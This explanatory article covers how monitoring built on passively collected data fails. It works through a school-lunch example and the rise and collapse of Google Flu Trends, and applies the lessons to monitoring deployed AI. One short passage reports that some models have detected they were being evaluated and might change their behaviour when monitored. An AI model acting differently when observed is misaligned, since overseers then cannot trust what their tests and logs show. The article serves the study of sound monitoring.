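# How monitoring systems built on passively collected behavioural data fail, and what that means for monitoring deployed AI

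## What passive monitoring measures

Passive monitoring means estimating what is happening in the world from records that people or machines produce for some other purpose. Shops keep till receipts to do their accounts. Phone networks log which mast a handset is using so that calls get through. Search engines store queries to improve their results. Researchers have used records like these, known as passive data, to follow spending, travel and illness. The most closely studied attempt is Google Flu Trends, in which Google tried to estimate flu levels from people's searches. AI companies, researchers and governments now monitor AI systems in much the same way, using news stories about harm, logs of conversations, and records of what AI agents (programs that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) do.

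### From event to estimate

Suppose the event is that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and the user falls ill. Some of the people involved leave a trace, such as the user's online complaint or a relative's call to a newspaper, but many do nothing. Next, somebody records the trace. For instance, the newspaper prints the story and an editor adds it to a public database of AI incidents. A model, which may be elaborate or just a monthly tally, then turns the database entries into an estimate of how often chatbots give harmful medical advice. Finally, a regulator or the developer acts on the estimate. The action can change the next round of data, for example when a press conference about dangerous chatbots leads reporters to look for more cases.

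Events drop out all along this chain. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record has to survive, the record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. For illustration, if 70% of harms passed each filter, about 12% would reach the database (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). If 79% passed each filter, about 24% would. A modest improvement at every filter could therefore double the number of entries even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

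In a designed measurement, the investigator chooses what to sample and knows, at least roughly, how likely a case is to be recorded. A health agency that wants to know how many adults smoke can draw 2,000 names at random from a register of 2 million. Because the agency drew the sample, it knows that every adult had a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection. If everyone answers truthfully and 300 say yes, then about 300,000 adults smoke, give or take about 31,000. A laboratory running a test has similar control. It chooses the samples and has already tried the test on samples whose status it knew, so it has a fair idea how often the test misses. With passive data, nobody sets the chance that an event enters the record, and usually nobody knows it.

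Researchers use passive data mostly because surveys are slow and expensive, and people forget, refuse or lie. Passive records already exist, often in enormous numbers, and new ones arrive by the minute. Nobody has to question the subjects, so they have less reason to change their behaviour because they are being measured. Salganik's *Bit by Bit* (2017), a textbook on social research with digital data, lists ten common characteristics of such sources. Three generally help the researcher: the data are big, always on and nonreactive, meaning that measuring behaviour tends not to alter it. The other seven generally cause problems; for example, the data are incomplete, nonrepresentative and drifting. Salganik attributes many of the ten to the fact that nobody created the data for research. He also observes that social scientists tend to be quick to see the weaknesses of repurposed data, while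 data scientists tend to be quick to see its strengths.

### A school cook's estimate

The field's vocabulary is easiest to learn from a small example. A school cook needs to know by half past nine how many pupils are in the building. Teachers take a register every morning, but the office compiles the registers only on Fridays, so the cook counts the coat pegs in use. When she compared last term's peg counts with the registers, she found 8 occupied pegs for every 10 pupils present. Today she counts 240 occupied pegs, so she prepares 300 lunches.

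The number of pupils present is the *target*, the quantity the system is meant to track. The occupied pegs are the *proxy*, a signal the cook uses in place of the target because she can see it sooner. The registers are the *reference series*. They arrive later but are more trustworthy, so she fitted her ratio to them and can check it against them. Her figure of 300 is a *nowcast*, an estimate of a current value whose official figure has not arrived yet.

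The cook's method can go wrong in three ways, and each one enters the chain at a different place.

On the first warm day of April, many children leave their coats at home. The cook counts 150 coats on the pegs, applies her old ratio and cooks for 188 pupils, but 300 are in class. The link between event and trace has changed, because the same attendance now leaves fewer coats. Statisticians call this *nonstationarity*, a change over time in the process that generates the data, which means a model fitted to past data no longer holds.

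After half-term the children start hanging sports bags on the empty pegs. The count of occupied pegs rises to 280, so the cook makes 350 lunches. An occupied peg may now hold a bag instead of a coat, so the fault is at the recording stage, in what the signal stands for. This is *proxy drift*, a form of nonstationarity in which a change in the platform, the definition, the detector or the party being watched changes what the recorded signal means.

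The 60 infants keep their coats in their own classroom, which is why the cook found 8 pegs per 10 pupils. When a stomach bug keeps 40 infants at home, the corridor looks the same and the nowcast stays at 300, though only 260 children are in school. The pegs are an *unrepresentative sample*, meaning that the chance of appearing in the data is related to what the cook wants to measure. The gap arises before anyone records anything, so counting the corridor pegs every hour would not close it.

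All these kinds of error have counterparts in survey research, which has long had a scheme for tracking them step by step. *TED-On* (2019) adapts that scheme to traces from online platforms and adds errors specific to them. Its main concern is that researchers use traces left by a platform's users to make claims about a wider population, which is the infants' problem on a larger scale.

### What a count contains

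Much monitoring, of AI especially, comes down to counting reports. On average, a count of reports is the product of three quantities:

**recorded count = exposure × harm rate × recording probability**

*Exposure* is the number of occasions on which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The *harm rate* is the share of those occasions on which harm does occur. The *recording probability* is the chance that a harm, once it occurs, ends up in the data. Mengesha and colleagues' method starts by separating these three quantities, because a raw count combines them.

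Take an imaginary AI product over two years.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (exposure) | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | × 0.5 |
| Harms that happened | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Recording probability | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Reports | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

Reports triple even though the product has become half as dangerous per use. It injures 50% more people because many more people use it. Anyone who sees only the bottom row has one equation with three unknowns, and reports would also triple if the product had become three times as dangerous and nothing else had changed.

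Dividing reports by exposure corrects for the growth in use but not for the doubled recording probability. In this example, it gives one report per million uses in both years, even though the risk per use halved. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are safer to read than levels, because a constant bias cancels when one year is divided by another. This works only if the bias stays constant, and press interest in a fast-growing technology seldom does.

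Counts this small also vary by chance. A system that averages 10 reports a year will produce between 4 and 17 in the great majority of years, even if the underlying conditions stay the same. The identity holds only if every report is of a real harm. When software detects the harms, the identity needs a separate term for false alarms, which can outnumber real cases when the harm is rare.

The imaginary product has a fairly close real counterpart. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many US conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm ended with a chatbot encouraging them, or failing to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. Entries fully matching this description in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news articles, rose from 2 to 12. The paper estimates that conversations seeking such support rose from about 4 million to 12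 million, and that those that went badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Entries therefore rose sixfold while the share of conversations that went badly fell from about 60% to about 33%. By these estimates, entries per bad conversation rose about 3.6-fold, but this ratio is only loosely a recording probability because several of the 2025 entries describe safety tests or general warnings rather than single cases.

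The fall from 60% to 33% depends mainly on OpenAI's grading of its own successive models, which the paper extends to competitors' chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues read those grades as roughly 60% undesired responses until July 2025 and 8% by the last three months of that year. The calculation also takes OpenAI's estimate that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applies it to every chatbot in every month of both years. An error in that estimate would change the totals a great deal but barely affect the rate, because the 0.15% appears in both the bad conversations and all conversations and cancels. After allowing for uncertainty, the paper assigns a 58.6% probability to its "mitigating" category, in which exposure grows and harm per exposure does not, and 31.6% to the trends being too weak to classify.

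### How people watch deployed AI

The fullest official survey of the field comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4, defines the post-deployment period as the time after an AI system enters at least partial working operation, and monitoring as any type of measurement during that period, "potentially continuous", including tracking, evaluation and data collection. Its scope is limited to the system and the components it directly interacts with, which excludes measures such as how many firms have adopted AI. The definition is broader than passive monitoring because it also covers field studies set up on purpose.

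They sort the work into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: how people interact with it, and whether its outputs are transparent and of high quality
- security: where it is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and other rules
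- large-scale impacts: its wide downstream effects, including on what the document calls human flourishing

One reason to monitor AI systems in use, as well as testing them beforehand, is that testers cannot anticipate everything users will do. A second reason, which does not apply to monitoring in schools, is that AI systems may act differently in tests. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises this suspicion. Records of ordinary use may not avoid the problem, because the same document cites warnings that a system aware of being monitored could adjust its behaviour there too. Salganik counts it among the strengths of passive data that it is nonreactive, meaning that being observed does not change the behaviour recorded, but for AI this needs to be checked rather than assumed.

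News-based incident databases and developers' usage logs are both ways of monitoring deployed systems with passive data. The databases collect published accounts of harm, which analysts count. They can cover any company's product, but they include only harms that someone noticed and a news outlet reported. Usage logs are far larger and record the conversation itself, so a developer can search them for a given behaviour and estimate how common it is. But only the developer has the logs, and they don't show what happens after a conversation ends. Rao and colleagues repeat a caution that Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising patterns in its users' conversations, cannot definitively establish what a user intended, and that its findings may not apply to other companies' systems.

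The remaining approach is to have a monitor, often another AI model, read the activity of agents and raise an alarm. This monitor has to detect individual events rather than estimate a rate, so a figure that is right on average is of little use to someone who needs to stop a particular agent. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for handling agents that act outside their instructions. One is to monitor for unexpected activity, and the next is to validate and secure the monitors. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

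Validation is what the field mostly lacks. Rao and colleagues call its best practices, validated methodologies and common terminology "nascent", and list the absence of trusted guidelines for methods and tools among the main gaps. Their evidence is testimony: notes from three workshops in spring 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees, and a review of 87 papers that stopped at June 2025. It shows what practitioners find difficult and does not test any monitoring method. Later documents give little sign that the gap has closed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, still places monitoring, evidence collection and the sharing of incident information under future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.)

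One barrier listed in the March document is that correct labels for what a deployed system did are often late, expensive or nonexistent. This affects everything above, because a reference series would have to be built from those labels. The cook finds out on Friday how wrong she was on Tuesday, and Google could compare its flu estimates with official figures that came out a week or two later. But a company that estimates how often its chatbot misleads people may have nothing to compare the estimate with.

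## Google Flu Trends: how it worked and why it failed

Google Flu Trends tried to anticipate the official flu figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Every week, nearly 3,000 health care providers tell the CDC how many patients they saw and how many of those had influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or a sore throat. The CDC turns these reports into a percentage of visits and publishes it a week or two later. Google Flu Trends was designed to estimate this percentage and was judged against it. Google fitted its model to past values, then used people's searches to estimate the latest one before the CDC published it.

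### Building the model

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) describe the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They counted how often people in each state entered each of the 50 million most common US search queries from 2003 to 2008, week by week. A query meant an exact string of words, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" had separate counts. They divided each count by all searches in that state and week, so that a query's score would not rise just because more people were using Google.

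The Google team fitted the model to CDC percentages for nine regions over 128 weeks, a total of 1,152 data points. They tested each query separately in every region, which meant fitting 450 million models. In each test, the software fitted the query to 96 of the 128 weeks and checked its estimates against the other 32, then repeated this with a different 32 until it had checked every week. The team ranked the queries by their average correlation with the CDC figures in these checks, without giving the software any other information about flu.

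Finally, the team had to choose how many of the top queries to use. They added up the queries' search shares one query at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and the total matched the held-out CDC data best with 45 queries. The match got sharply worse when they added query 81, "oscar nominations".

The final model is a straight line on a log-odds scale:

**logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε**

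P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, and Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries. Logit(P) is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), which keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%. The constants β₀ and β₁ are the same in all nine regions, and ε is the error. For example, suppose β₁ is 1 and, in one week, 0.1% of searches use one of these queries and 2% of visits are for flu-like illness. If the share of searches doubles to 0.2%, the estimate rises to about 3.9%.

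The equation's only input is Q. It has no term for the time of year, news coverage of flu or the CDC's latest figure, so the estimate rises whenever those searches do, whatever the reason.

The early estimates closely matched CDC data. Across the nine regions, their average correlation was 0.90 with the data used for fitting and 0.97 with data from 42 later weeks that the team had set aside. During the 2007–08 season, the team sent the CDC weekly estimates one to two weeks ahead of the official reports. Google opened the service to the public in November 2008.

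Ginsberg and colleagues warned that worried but healthy people might search for flu during a pandemic and inflate Google Flu Trends' estimates, and that the recall of a popular cold remedy could set off a false alarm. They thought the estimates were most useful as a reason to investigate further and collect direct measurements.

### Finding false matches among 50 million queries

With so many candidates and so few data points, some queries will match the flu curve for reasons that have nothing to do with flu. "High school basketball" made the top 100 because the basketball season, like the flu season, falls in winter. Google classified all 45 chosen queries as related to flu, but it classified 19 of the next 55 as unrelated, and those 19 made up more than half of the search volume of those 55.

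A rough calculation shows how having only four winters of fitting data raised the risk of chance matches. If all 50 million queries were random noise and the 128 weeks were independent of one another, the highest correlation between any query and the flu figures would be about 0.46, far too low to make the list. But the weeks are not independent, because flu rises and falls in one long hump each winter. If they amounted to ten independent observations, the highest correlation would be about 0.99. Many real queries also peak in winter, so they are more likely than random noise to correlate strongly with the flu figures.

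Google used two safeguards against spurious matches. It favoured queries that matched the CDC data in all nine regions, since an accidental match is much more likely in one region than in nine. It also scored queries on weeks left out of the fitting. Both safeguards work well against pure chance but less well against queries that match only because they are seasonal, since winter reaches all nine regions and the basketball season recurs in the held-out weeks.

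In the best-known critique of the system, *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) say that the basketball queries should have been a warning of overfitting, or tuning a model to accidents of its training data. They say the developers threw out odd search terms ad hoc, but Ginsberg and colleagues describe an automatic cut-off at the point where adding queries stopped improving the model. This cut-off removes queries that fit badly but keeps any seasonal query that fits well.

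Many of the surviving queries were about winter illness in general, and Lazer and colleagues concluded that the first version was "part flu detector, part winter detector". *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study from Google and the CDC, broke down the original list by search volume. Complications such as pneumonia made up 42%, related diseases such as strep throat 16%, antibiotics 12%, cold and flu remedies 12%, and symptoms of flu itself only 8%. People also get bronchitis and strep throat in winters with little flu.

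"The Parable of Google Flu" called the underlying mistake *big data hubris*, the often unstated assumption that big data can replace traditional data collection and analysis rather than add to them. This criticism applies more to much of the excitement around Flu Trends than to the 2009 paper, which recommended following up its estimates with direct measurement. Still, the model ignored the CDC's most recent figures, which made its estimates less accurate.

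### The missed wave of 2009

In the spring of 2009, a new H1N1 strain, "swine flu", spread from Mexico to the United States. Because the outbreak came outside winter, it would show how much of the model's success had depended on the season.

Flu Trends missed almost all of the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic in spring 2009. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) compared ten seasons of its estimates with official records in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. For each season, they estimated how much flu-like illness to expect without an epidemic and added up everything above that baseline. Flu Trends picked up about 3% of the excess illness in the CDC's national figures for spring 2009. In New York City, where the outbreak was worst, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the Flu Trends estimate for New York State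 peaked at 1.4%.

Google launched a rebuilt model on 24 September 2009, using CDC data from the first months of the pandemic. According to Cook and colleagues, it used about 160 queries instead of about 40, and only 11 appeared on both lists. Searches about flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69% of the query volume, while searches about complications and their symptoms fell from 48% to 17%. For the first wave, from late March to early August, the correlation with the CDC data was 0.29 for the old model and 0.95 for the new one.

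Google had fitted the new model to those same weeks, so the 0.95 does not show how well it could forecast. The autumn wave was a better test because most of it came after the fitting ended. Nationally, the new model did well, with a correlation of 0.985 and a peak of 7.1% against the CDC's 7.7%. In New York City, though, its estimates peaked three weeks early.

Cook and colleagues offer several reasons for the miss. People searched less for bronchitis and pneumonia than in earlier outbreaks, and they may use different words when they fall ill in summer than in winter. Patients may also have been quicker to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised the CDC's figures without any change in the amount of flu. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept following the CDC data, while searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell well short, most of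 all in the second wave. The shortfall could mean that the new virus led to fewer searches about complications, or that the model had partly been measuring winter, since the second wave peaked in October, before the usual flu season. Either way, the relationship between flu and searches was nonstationary, meaning that the same amount of flu now produced fewer of the searches on Google's list.

Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29 for the original model in the first wave. Olson and colleagues report an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.91 for the same model over almost the same period, or a correlation of about 0.95. The difference is probably due to the choice of weeks. Cook and colleagues started about four weeks earlier and left out two weeks of intense media attention around the start of May, which Olson and colleagues kept.

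Correlation was a poor measure in any case, because it ignores scale. If the true figures for three weeks are 2%, 4% and 6% and a model gives 1.1%, 1.2% and 1.3%, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model shows almost none of the rise. Olson and colleagues recommend judging such systems by how well they estimate when an epidemic starts, when it peaks and how much illness it causes in total.

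### The winter of 2012–13

Three years later the rebuilt model failed in the opposite direction, overestimating flu. Flu came early to the United States in the winter of 2012–13 and was moderately severe, but Flu Trends' estimates made the season look by far the worst in over a decade. Winstein's *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (2013) charted a gap of 6.3 percentage points between Google's estimate and the CDC's figure for the week ending 19 January. *When Google got flu wrong* (Butler, 2013), a news report in *Nature*, brought the error to wide attention the following month.

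Olson and colleagues' national figures for the two failures look like this:

| | Spring 2009 | Winter 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Model in use | Original | Rebuilt |
| Peak according to the CDC | 2.7% of visits | 6.1% of visits |
| Peak according to Flu Trends | 1.5% | 10.6% |
| Excess illness, relative to the CDC's | 3% | 268% |
| R² with CDC data | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The bottom row is nearly the same for a model that missed an epidemic and a model that almost tripled one.

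*Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), the company's own review, names the start and the peak of the flu season as the main measures of accuracy and the number of cases as generally secondary. By Olson and colleagues' analysis, Flu Trends was wrong on both main measures in the 2012–13 season, putting the start eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late.

Lazer and colleagues found that Flu Trends overestimated flu-like illness in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. In the 2011–12 season, which got much less attention, its estimates were more than 50% too high. If the estimate was too high one week, it was likely to be too high the next, and the size of the error varied with the time of year. Anyone who compared the estimates with the CDC's figures as they came out could have used these patterns to correct them.

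Lazer and colleagues compared Flu Trends with two simple alternatives to see how much more accurate Google's estimates could have been. One projected current illness levels from published CDC figures, with a seasonal adjustment. The other combined those figures with Flu Trends and its recent errors. They measured the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between an estimate and the CDC's eventual figure, in percentage points of doctor visits.

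| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC data alone | 0.311 |
| Flu Trends and older CDC data together | 0.232 |

A projection from CDC data alone was more accurate than Google's model, even when the data were three weeks old. But adding the search data to the CDC data cut the projection's error by about a quarter, so the searches did contain information that the official figures lacked.

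Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, found an even simpler correction. They used only the percentage change in Google's estimate from one week to the next, multiplied it by 0.65, and applied the result to the CDC's latest figure. If the CDC's last figure was 4% and Google's estimate had risen from 8% to 10%, an increase of 25%, the corrected estimate would be 4% × (1 + 0.65 × 0.25), or 4.65%. Google's estimates can be double the true figure without affecting the result, as long as they are double in both weeks.

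With this correction, the estimated 2012–13 peak was 5.9%, compared with the CDC's 6.1%. Martin and colleagues also fitted the multiplier using only data from before that season and got 0.66, so Google could have made the correction before the failure.

### Media panic or a changed search engine

Google blamed the error on alarming news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season, which it said led people who were not ill to search for flu. Google already had "spike detectors" to filter out sudden surges of such searches, but according to InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It*, it had built them for surges of three days to a week, and the 2012–13 surges lasted for months. Because the 2009 model seemed to be working, Google had also not updated it every year, although Cook and colleagues had said in 2011 that annual updates would continue.

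Lazer and colleagues put more weight on *algorithm dynamics*, meaning changes that engineers make to improve a commercial service and changes in how customers use it. Google's official search blog reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. Two earlier changes looked especially relevant because they could increase flu searches without any increase in illness. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, so someone who searched for flu might be prompted to search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough", which could lead them to search for how to tell flu from a cold.

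This would be proxy drift, since the same search is now weaker evidence that the searcher is sick. Lazer and colleagues distinguish it from deliberate manipulation of the data, which they did not think had affected Flu Trends.

The researchers had some evidence for their explanation from Google Correlate, a public tool that found searches whose popularity followed a given curve. They used it to compare searches that matched Flu Trends with searches that matched the CDC data. Searches for flu treatments, and for the difference between flu and a cold, closely followed Flu Trends' errors. The first of the two changes also came shortly before the long run of overestimates began in August 2011. But Correlate gave only national data, while Google had chosen its queries by region, and Correlate returned none of the sample queries that Google had published. The results fit the explanation but do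 not show that the changes to the search engine caused the errors.

The timing strongly supports their case against the media explanation, because a panic in the winter of 2012–13 cannot account for a large overestimate the year before, when flu was mild. Their other argument, that the 2009 model had coped with earlier scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009, is weaker. Google had fitted that model to CDC data that included the bird flu scare and the first months of swine flu, so its performance during them proves little. Cook and colleagues also left two weeks out of their calculations because of "tremendous media attention", and those weeks appear in their charts as an "erratic period", which suggests that news coverage could throw the estimates off.

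In its next update, in October 2013, Google retuned the spike detectors and rebuilt the model with Elastic Net, a method that shrinks or drops less useful predictors. InformationWeek reports that with these changes, the estimates for the previous season would have been only about one percentage point from the CDC data. This is encouraging, but Google designed the changes after seeing that season's failure.

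Results on new data were mixed. Martin and colleagues found that estimates for the 2013–14 season, up to early March, peaked 9% too high, down from 74% the year before. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), a follow-up by Lazer's team, disputed that the problem had gone away. According to Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, the team objected that Google had based its fix on the assumption that the media were to blame. Google's spokeswoman pointed to a company blog post that called the work "an iterative process". The improvement does not show that Google's explanation was right, because the update changed both the statistical method and the handling of media surges.

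Both explanations may be partly right. Outsiders could not work out how much each contributed because Google never published the full list of queries. With that list and daily search counts, a researcher could have checked whether the excess searches rose and fell with news coverage, or began on the day Google changed its product and were mainly searches it had started to suggest. Lazer and colleagues thought even the few published examples were misleading, because they seemed only weakly related to Flu Trends or the CDC data. Olson and colleagues found it hard to explain the errors or recommend fixes without the queries.

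### What the CDC figures measured

All these comparisons treat the CDC's percentage as the true level of flu, but it measures doctor visits for a set of symptoms that several other infections also cause. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, cite studies in which between 20% and 70% of people with flu-like illness who were tested during flu season had flu.

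Ortiz and colleagues therefore compared Flu Trends with the results of flu tests from about 140 US laboratories. Over 166 weeks between 2003 and 2008, Flu Trends correlated at 0.94 with the CDC's illness figures but only 0.72 with the share of laboratory tests that were positive. The CDC's figures correlated at 0.85 with the laboratory results. Google had fitted search data to the CDC's figures, which were also a proxy for flu, and some accuracy was lost at each step.

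The size of the loss is less certain. When Ortiz and colleagues removed a small number of influential weeks, the correlations with the laboratory results rose to 0.82 for Flu Trends and 0.86 for the CDC figures, closing most of the gap between them. Most of those weeks came from the 2003–04 season, when flu arrived early and was intense. Ortiz and colleagues suggest that this may have changed how people searched, when they saw a doctor and whom doctors tested. If so, the laboratory series has a weakness too, because it covers only patients whose doctors sent a sample.

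The choice of reference series can also change when an epidemic appears to peak. In 2012–13 the CDC's figure, the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, peaked in the last week of December, three weeks before Flu Trends. Martin and colleagues point out that people see the doctor less over Christmas, which raises that percentage. The actual number of visits for flu-like illness peaked in the second week of January, only a week before Google's estimate. A holiday effect of that size could not explain the height of Google's peak.

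### The case for a milder verdict

By 2014 Flu Trends had gone from a showpiece for big data to a cautionary tale. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that the critics had gone too far. Doctors' offices often report late, so the CDC revises its percentages for weeks or even months after first publishing them. Most earlier studies, including that of Lazer and colleagues, had used the revised figures throughout, but an official deciding what to do in January 2013 had only the first version. Using a new archive of the figures as first published, Kandula and Shaman compared their errors with those of Flu Trends, taking the final figures as the truth.

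Flu Trends was still less accurate than the CDC's first figures. Excluding 2012–13, its mean squared error, an average of squared errors that gives large misses extra weight, was about 2.5 times the CDC's. The two errors were nearly equal in the region that includes California, but Google's was more than seven times as large in the southeastern states. In 2012–13 it was more than 30 times as large.

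They then corrected the estimates with a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. For each week, it used only the recent CDC figures and Flu Trends estimates that would have been available at the time. The correction reduced the mean squared error by 44% in the four ordinary seasons. For 2012–13, the error fell from 5.75 to 0.62, a reduction of 89%, although the paper's abstract gives 80%. The worst failure was therefore avoidable, as Martin and colleagues had already concluded with a simpler method.

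Kandula and Shaman's season-by-season results show that the CDC's first figure for a given week, published six days after the week ended, was more accurate than the corrected Flu Trends estimate in four seasons out of five. Yet they also say that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures. That comparison uses a CDC error of 0.301, about twice the 0.143 they report elsewhere for the first figures. The higher error appears to be for an estimate made a week ahead from earlier CDC data. If so, the comparison shows only that corrected Flu Trends was more accurate than that estimate.

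The value of Flu Trends lay in the six days after each week ended, when its estimate was already available and the corrected version was better than what the CDC data alone could offer. Kandula and Shaman also used it to help forecast flu one to four weeks ahead, which reduced the mean squared error of the forecasts from 0.761 to 0.605. They attribute much of the gain at longer range to the extra week of data, which left the forecasts one week less to cover.

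Their main complaint is that people judged Flu Trends as a replacement for official surveillance when its developers had proposed it as a supplement. That is fair to the developers' intention, but for most of the time it ran, the public version was a stand-alone estimate, while the version they defend depends on regular CDC figures to correct it. Leaving out the worst season also makes sense for measuring typical performance, but people rely on a flu monitor most when the season is unusual. Both they and Lazer's team found that combining search data with official data worked better than Flu Trends alone.

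### Closure

Google eventually took the same view. In October 2014, The New York Times' *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data* reported that the company had given the service a new engine that used CDC data. The change seems to have helped little. Kandula and Shaman found that the errors in 2014–15 were similar to those in some earlier seasons and that the final model was not markedly better than its predecessors.

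Google announced the end of its public flu estimates on 20 August 2015, in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Google Flu Trends site shuts down*, it would keep the old estimates public and send its search data directly to partners, including Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and the CDC. Kandula and Shaman note that Google never gave a reason, but they suspect that Flu Trends' reputation for overestimating flu contributed. Outside researchers were already building replacements. Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn*, described a model that updated itself with each week's CDC report. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, found that another replacement, ARGO, was more accurate than every earlier search-based model, including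 Flu Trends.

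## When the link between signal and event changes

Anyone who uses a fitted model assumes that the signal still relates to the target as it did when the data were collected, and this assumption becomes less reliable as the data age. Google updated its flu model three times in seven years. ARGO, one of the models that replaced it, was designed to re-estimate its coefficients every week.

### Three kinds of change

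X is the signal and Y is the target. P(X) and P(Y) describe how often each value of X and Y occurs. P(Y given X) is the chance of each value of Y among cases with a particular value of X.

P(X) can change while P(Y given X) stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose a health office predicts who has flu from people's ages, and a new university brings thousands of 20-year-olds to the town. If people of each age are as likely to have flu as before, only P(X) has changed, and a model that was right at every age is still right. But if the office fitted a straight line to people aged 40 to 80, its estimates for the students are guesses, and the students are now a large part of the town.

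P(Y) changes when the target becomes more or less common, for example when the flu season starts. If ill people and well people each behave as they did before, the change is called label shift. Monitors are meant to detect this kind of change, although some models do so badly.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y given X), which means that the same signal becomes stronger or weaker evidence of the target. A flu search might once have meant that the searcher was probably ill, and now mean only that the searcher watched the news. Concept drift can make a model wrong even about signals it has processed thousands of times.

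A town of 100,000 people shows the difference. In an ordinary week 2% of them are ill. Of the ill, 20% search for flu, and so do 0.1% of the well, which makes 400 + 98 = 498 searches. The health office knows these rates, so it can turn any number of searches into an estimate:

**share ill = (searches − 100) / 19,900**

If everyone were well, the town would make 100 searches, and each additional 1% of people ill adds 199. Searches could rise in a week when flu doubles, but also in a week when flu stays the same and news coverage raises the search rate among well people to 0.5%.

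| | Ordinary week | Flu doubles | News coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ill | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Searches by the ill | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Searches by the well | 98 | 96 | 490 |
| All searches | 498 | 896 | 890 |
| Share of searchers who are ill | 80% | 89% | 45% |
| The office's estimate | 2.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

In the news week, the office reports twice as much flu as there is, though no more people are ill. It sees only the total searches, and 896 is nearly the same as 890.

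When flu doubles, the formula gives the right answer because the ill and the well still search at their old rates. A model that gave each searcher an 80% chance of being ill and everyone else a 1.6% chance would be correct in an ordinary week, but when flu doubled it would give too low an estimate, 2.3%. A searcher is more likely to be ill when flu is more common, so a change in P(Y) also changes P(Y given X), which this model keeps fixed.

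The town's numbers overstate how closely searches track flu. Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues (2021), in *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking*, linked survey answers from about 650 people to their browsing records. People in households with flu symptoms made only 1.57 times as many flu searches as other people (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.34), compared with 200 times as many in the town. At a ratio of 1.57, a doubling of flu from 2% to 4% would raise searches by about 1%, which a very minor news story could also do. The true ratio during an illness is probably higher, because the survey asked about symptoms over a whole season rather than in the week of each search.

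The link also depends on who is ill. In the same survey, fathers made more than eight times as many flu searches when their children had symptoms, although the interval is wide, from about 2 to 42. Mothers searched a lot whether or not their children were ill. A flu strain that spread mainly among children could therefore change the average link between searches and illness even if nobody changed their search habits.

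### Detecting drift

The drift detectors that are easiest to run look only at the signals, X, because new signals keep arriving and don't need labels. One common choice, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares a batch of old signals with a batch of new ones. For every possible value, it calculates the share of each batch that falls below that value, and it reports the largest gap between the two shares.

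In the town, this kind of detector would raise an alarm both when flu doubled and when the news coverage began, although the office's formula was wrong only in the second case. It can also miss a failure. Suppose flu halves to 1,000 people in the same week that a news story triples searching among the well to 0.3%. The ill now make 200 searches and the well make 297, for a total of 497, compared with 498 before. P(X) has hardly moved, so the estimate stays at 2%, twice the true figure. The share of searchers who are ill has fallen from 80% to 40%, but no analysis of the search counts could reveal this.

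Fresh labels could show that the link between searches and illness has changed. If the office phoned 50 randomly chosen searchers, about 20 would say they were ill this week, compared with about 40 in an ordinary week.

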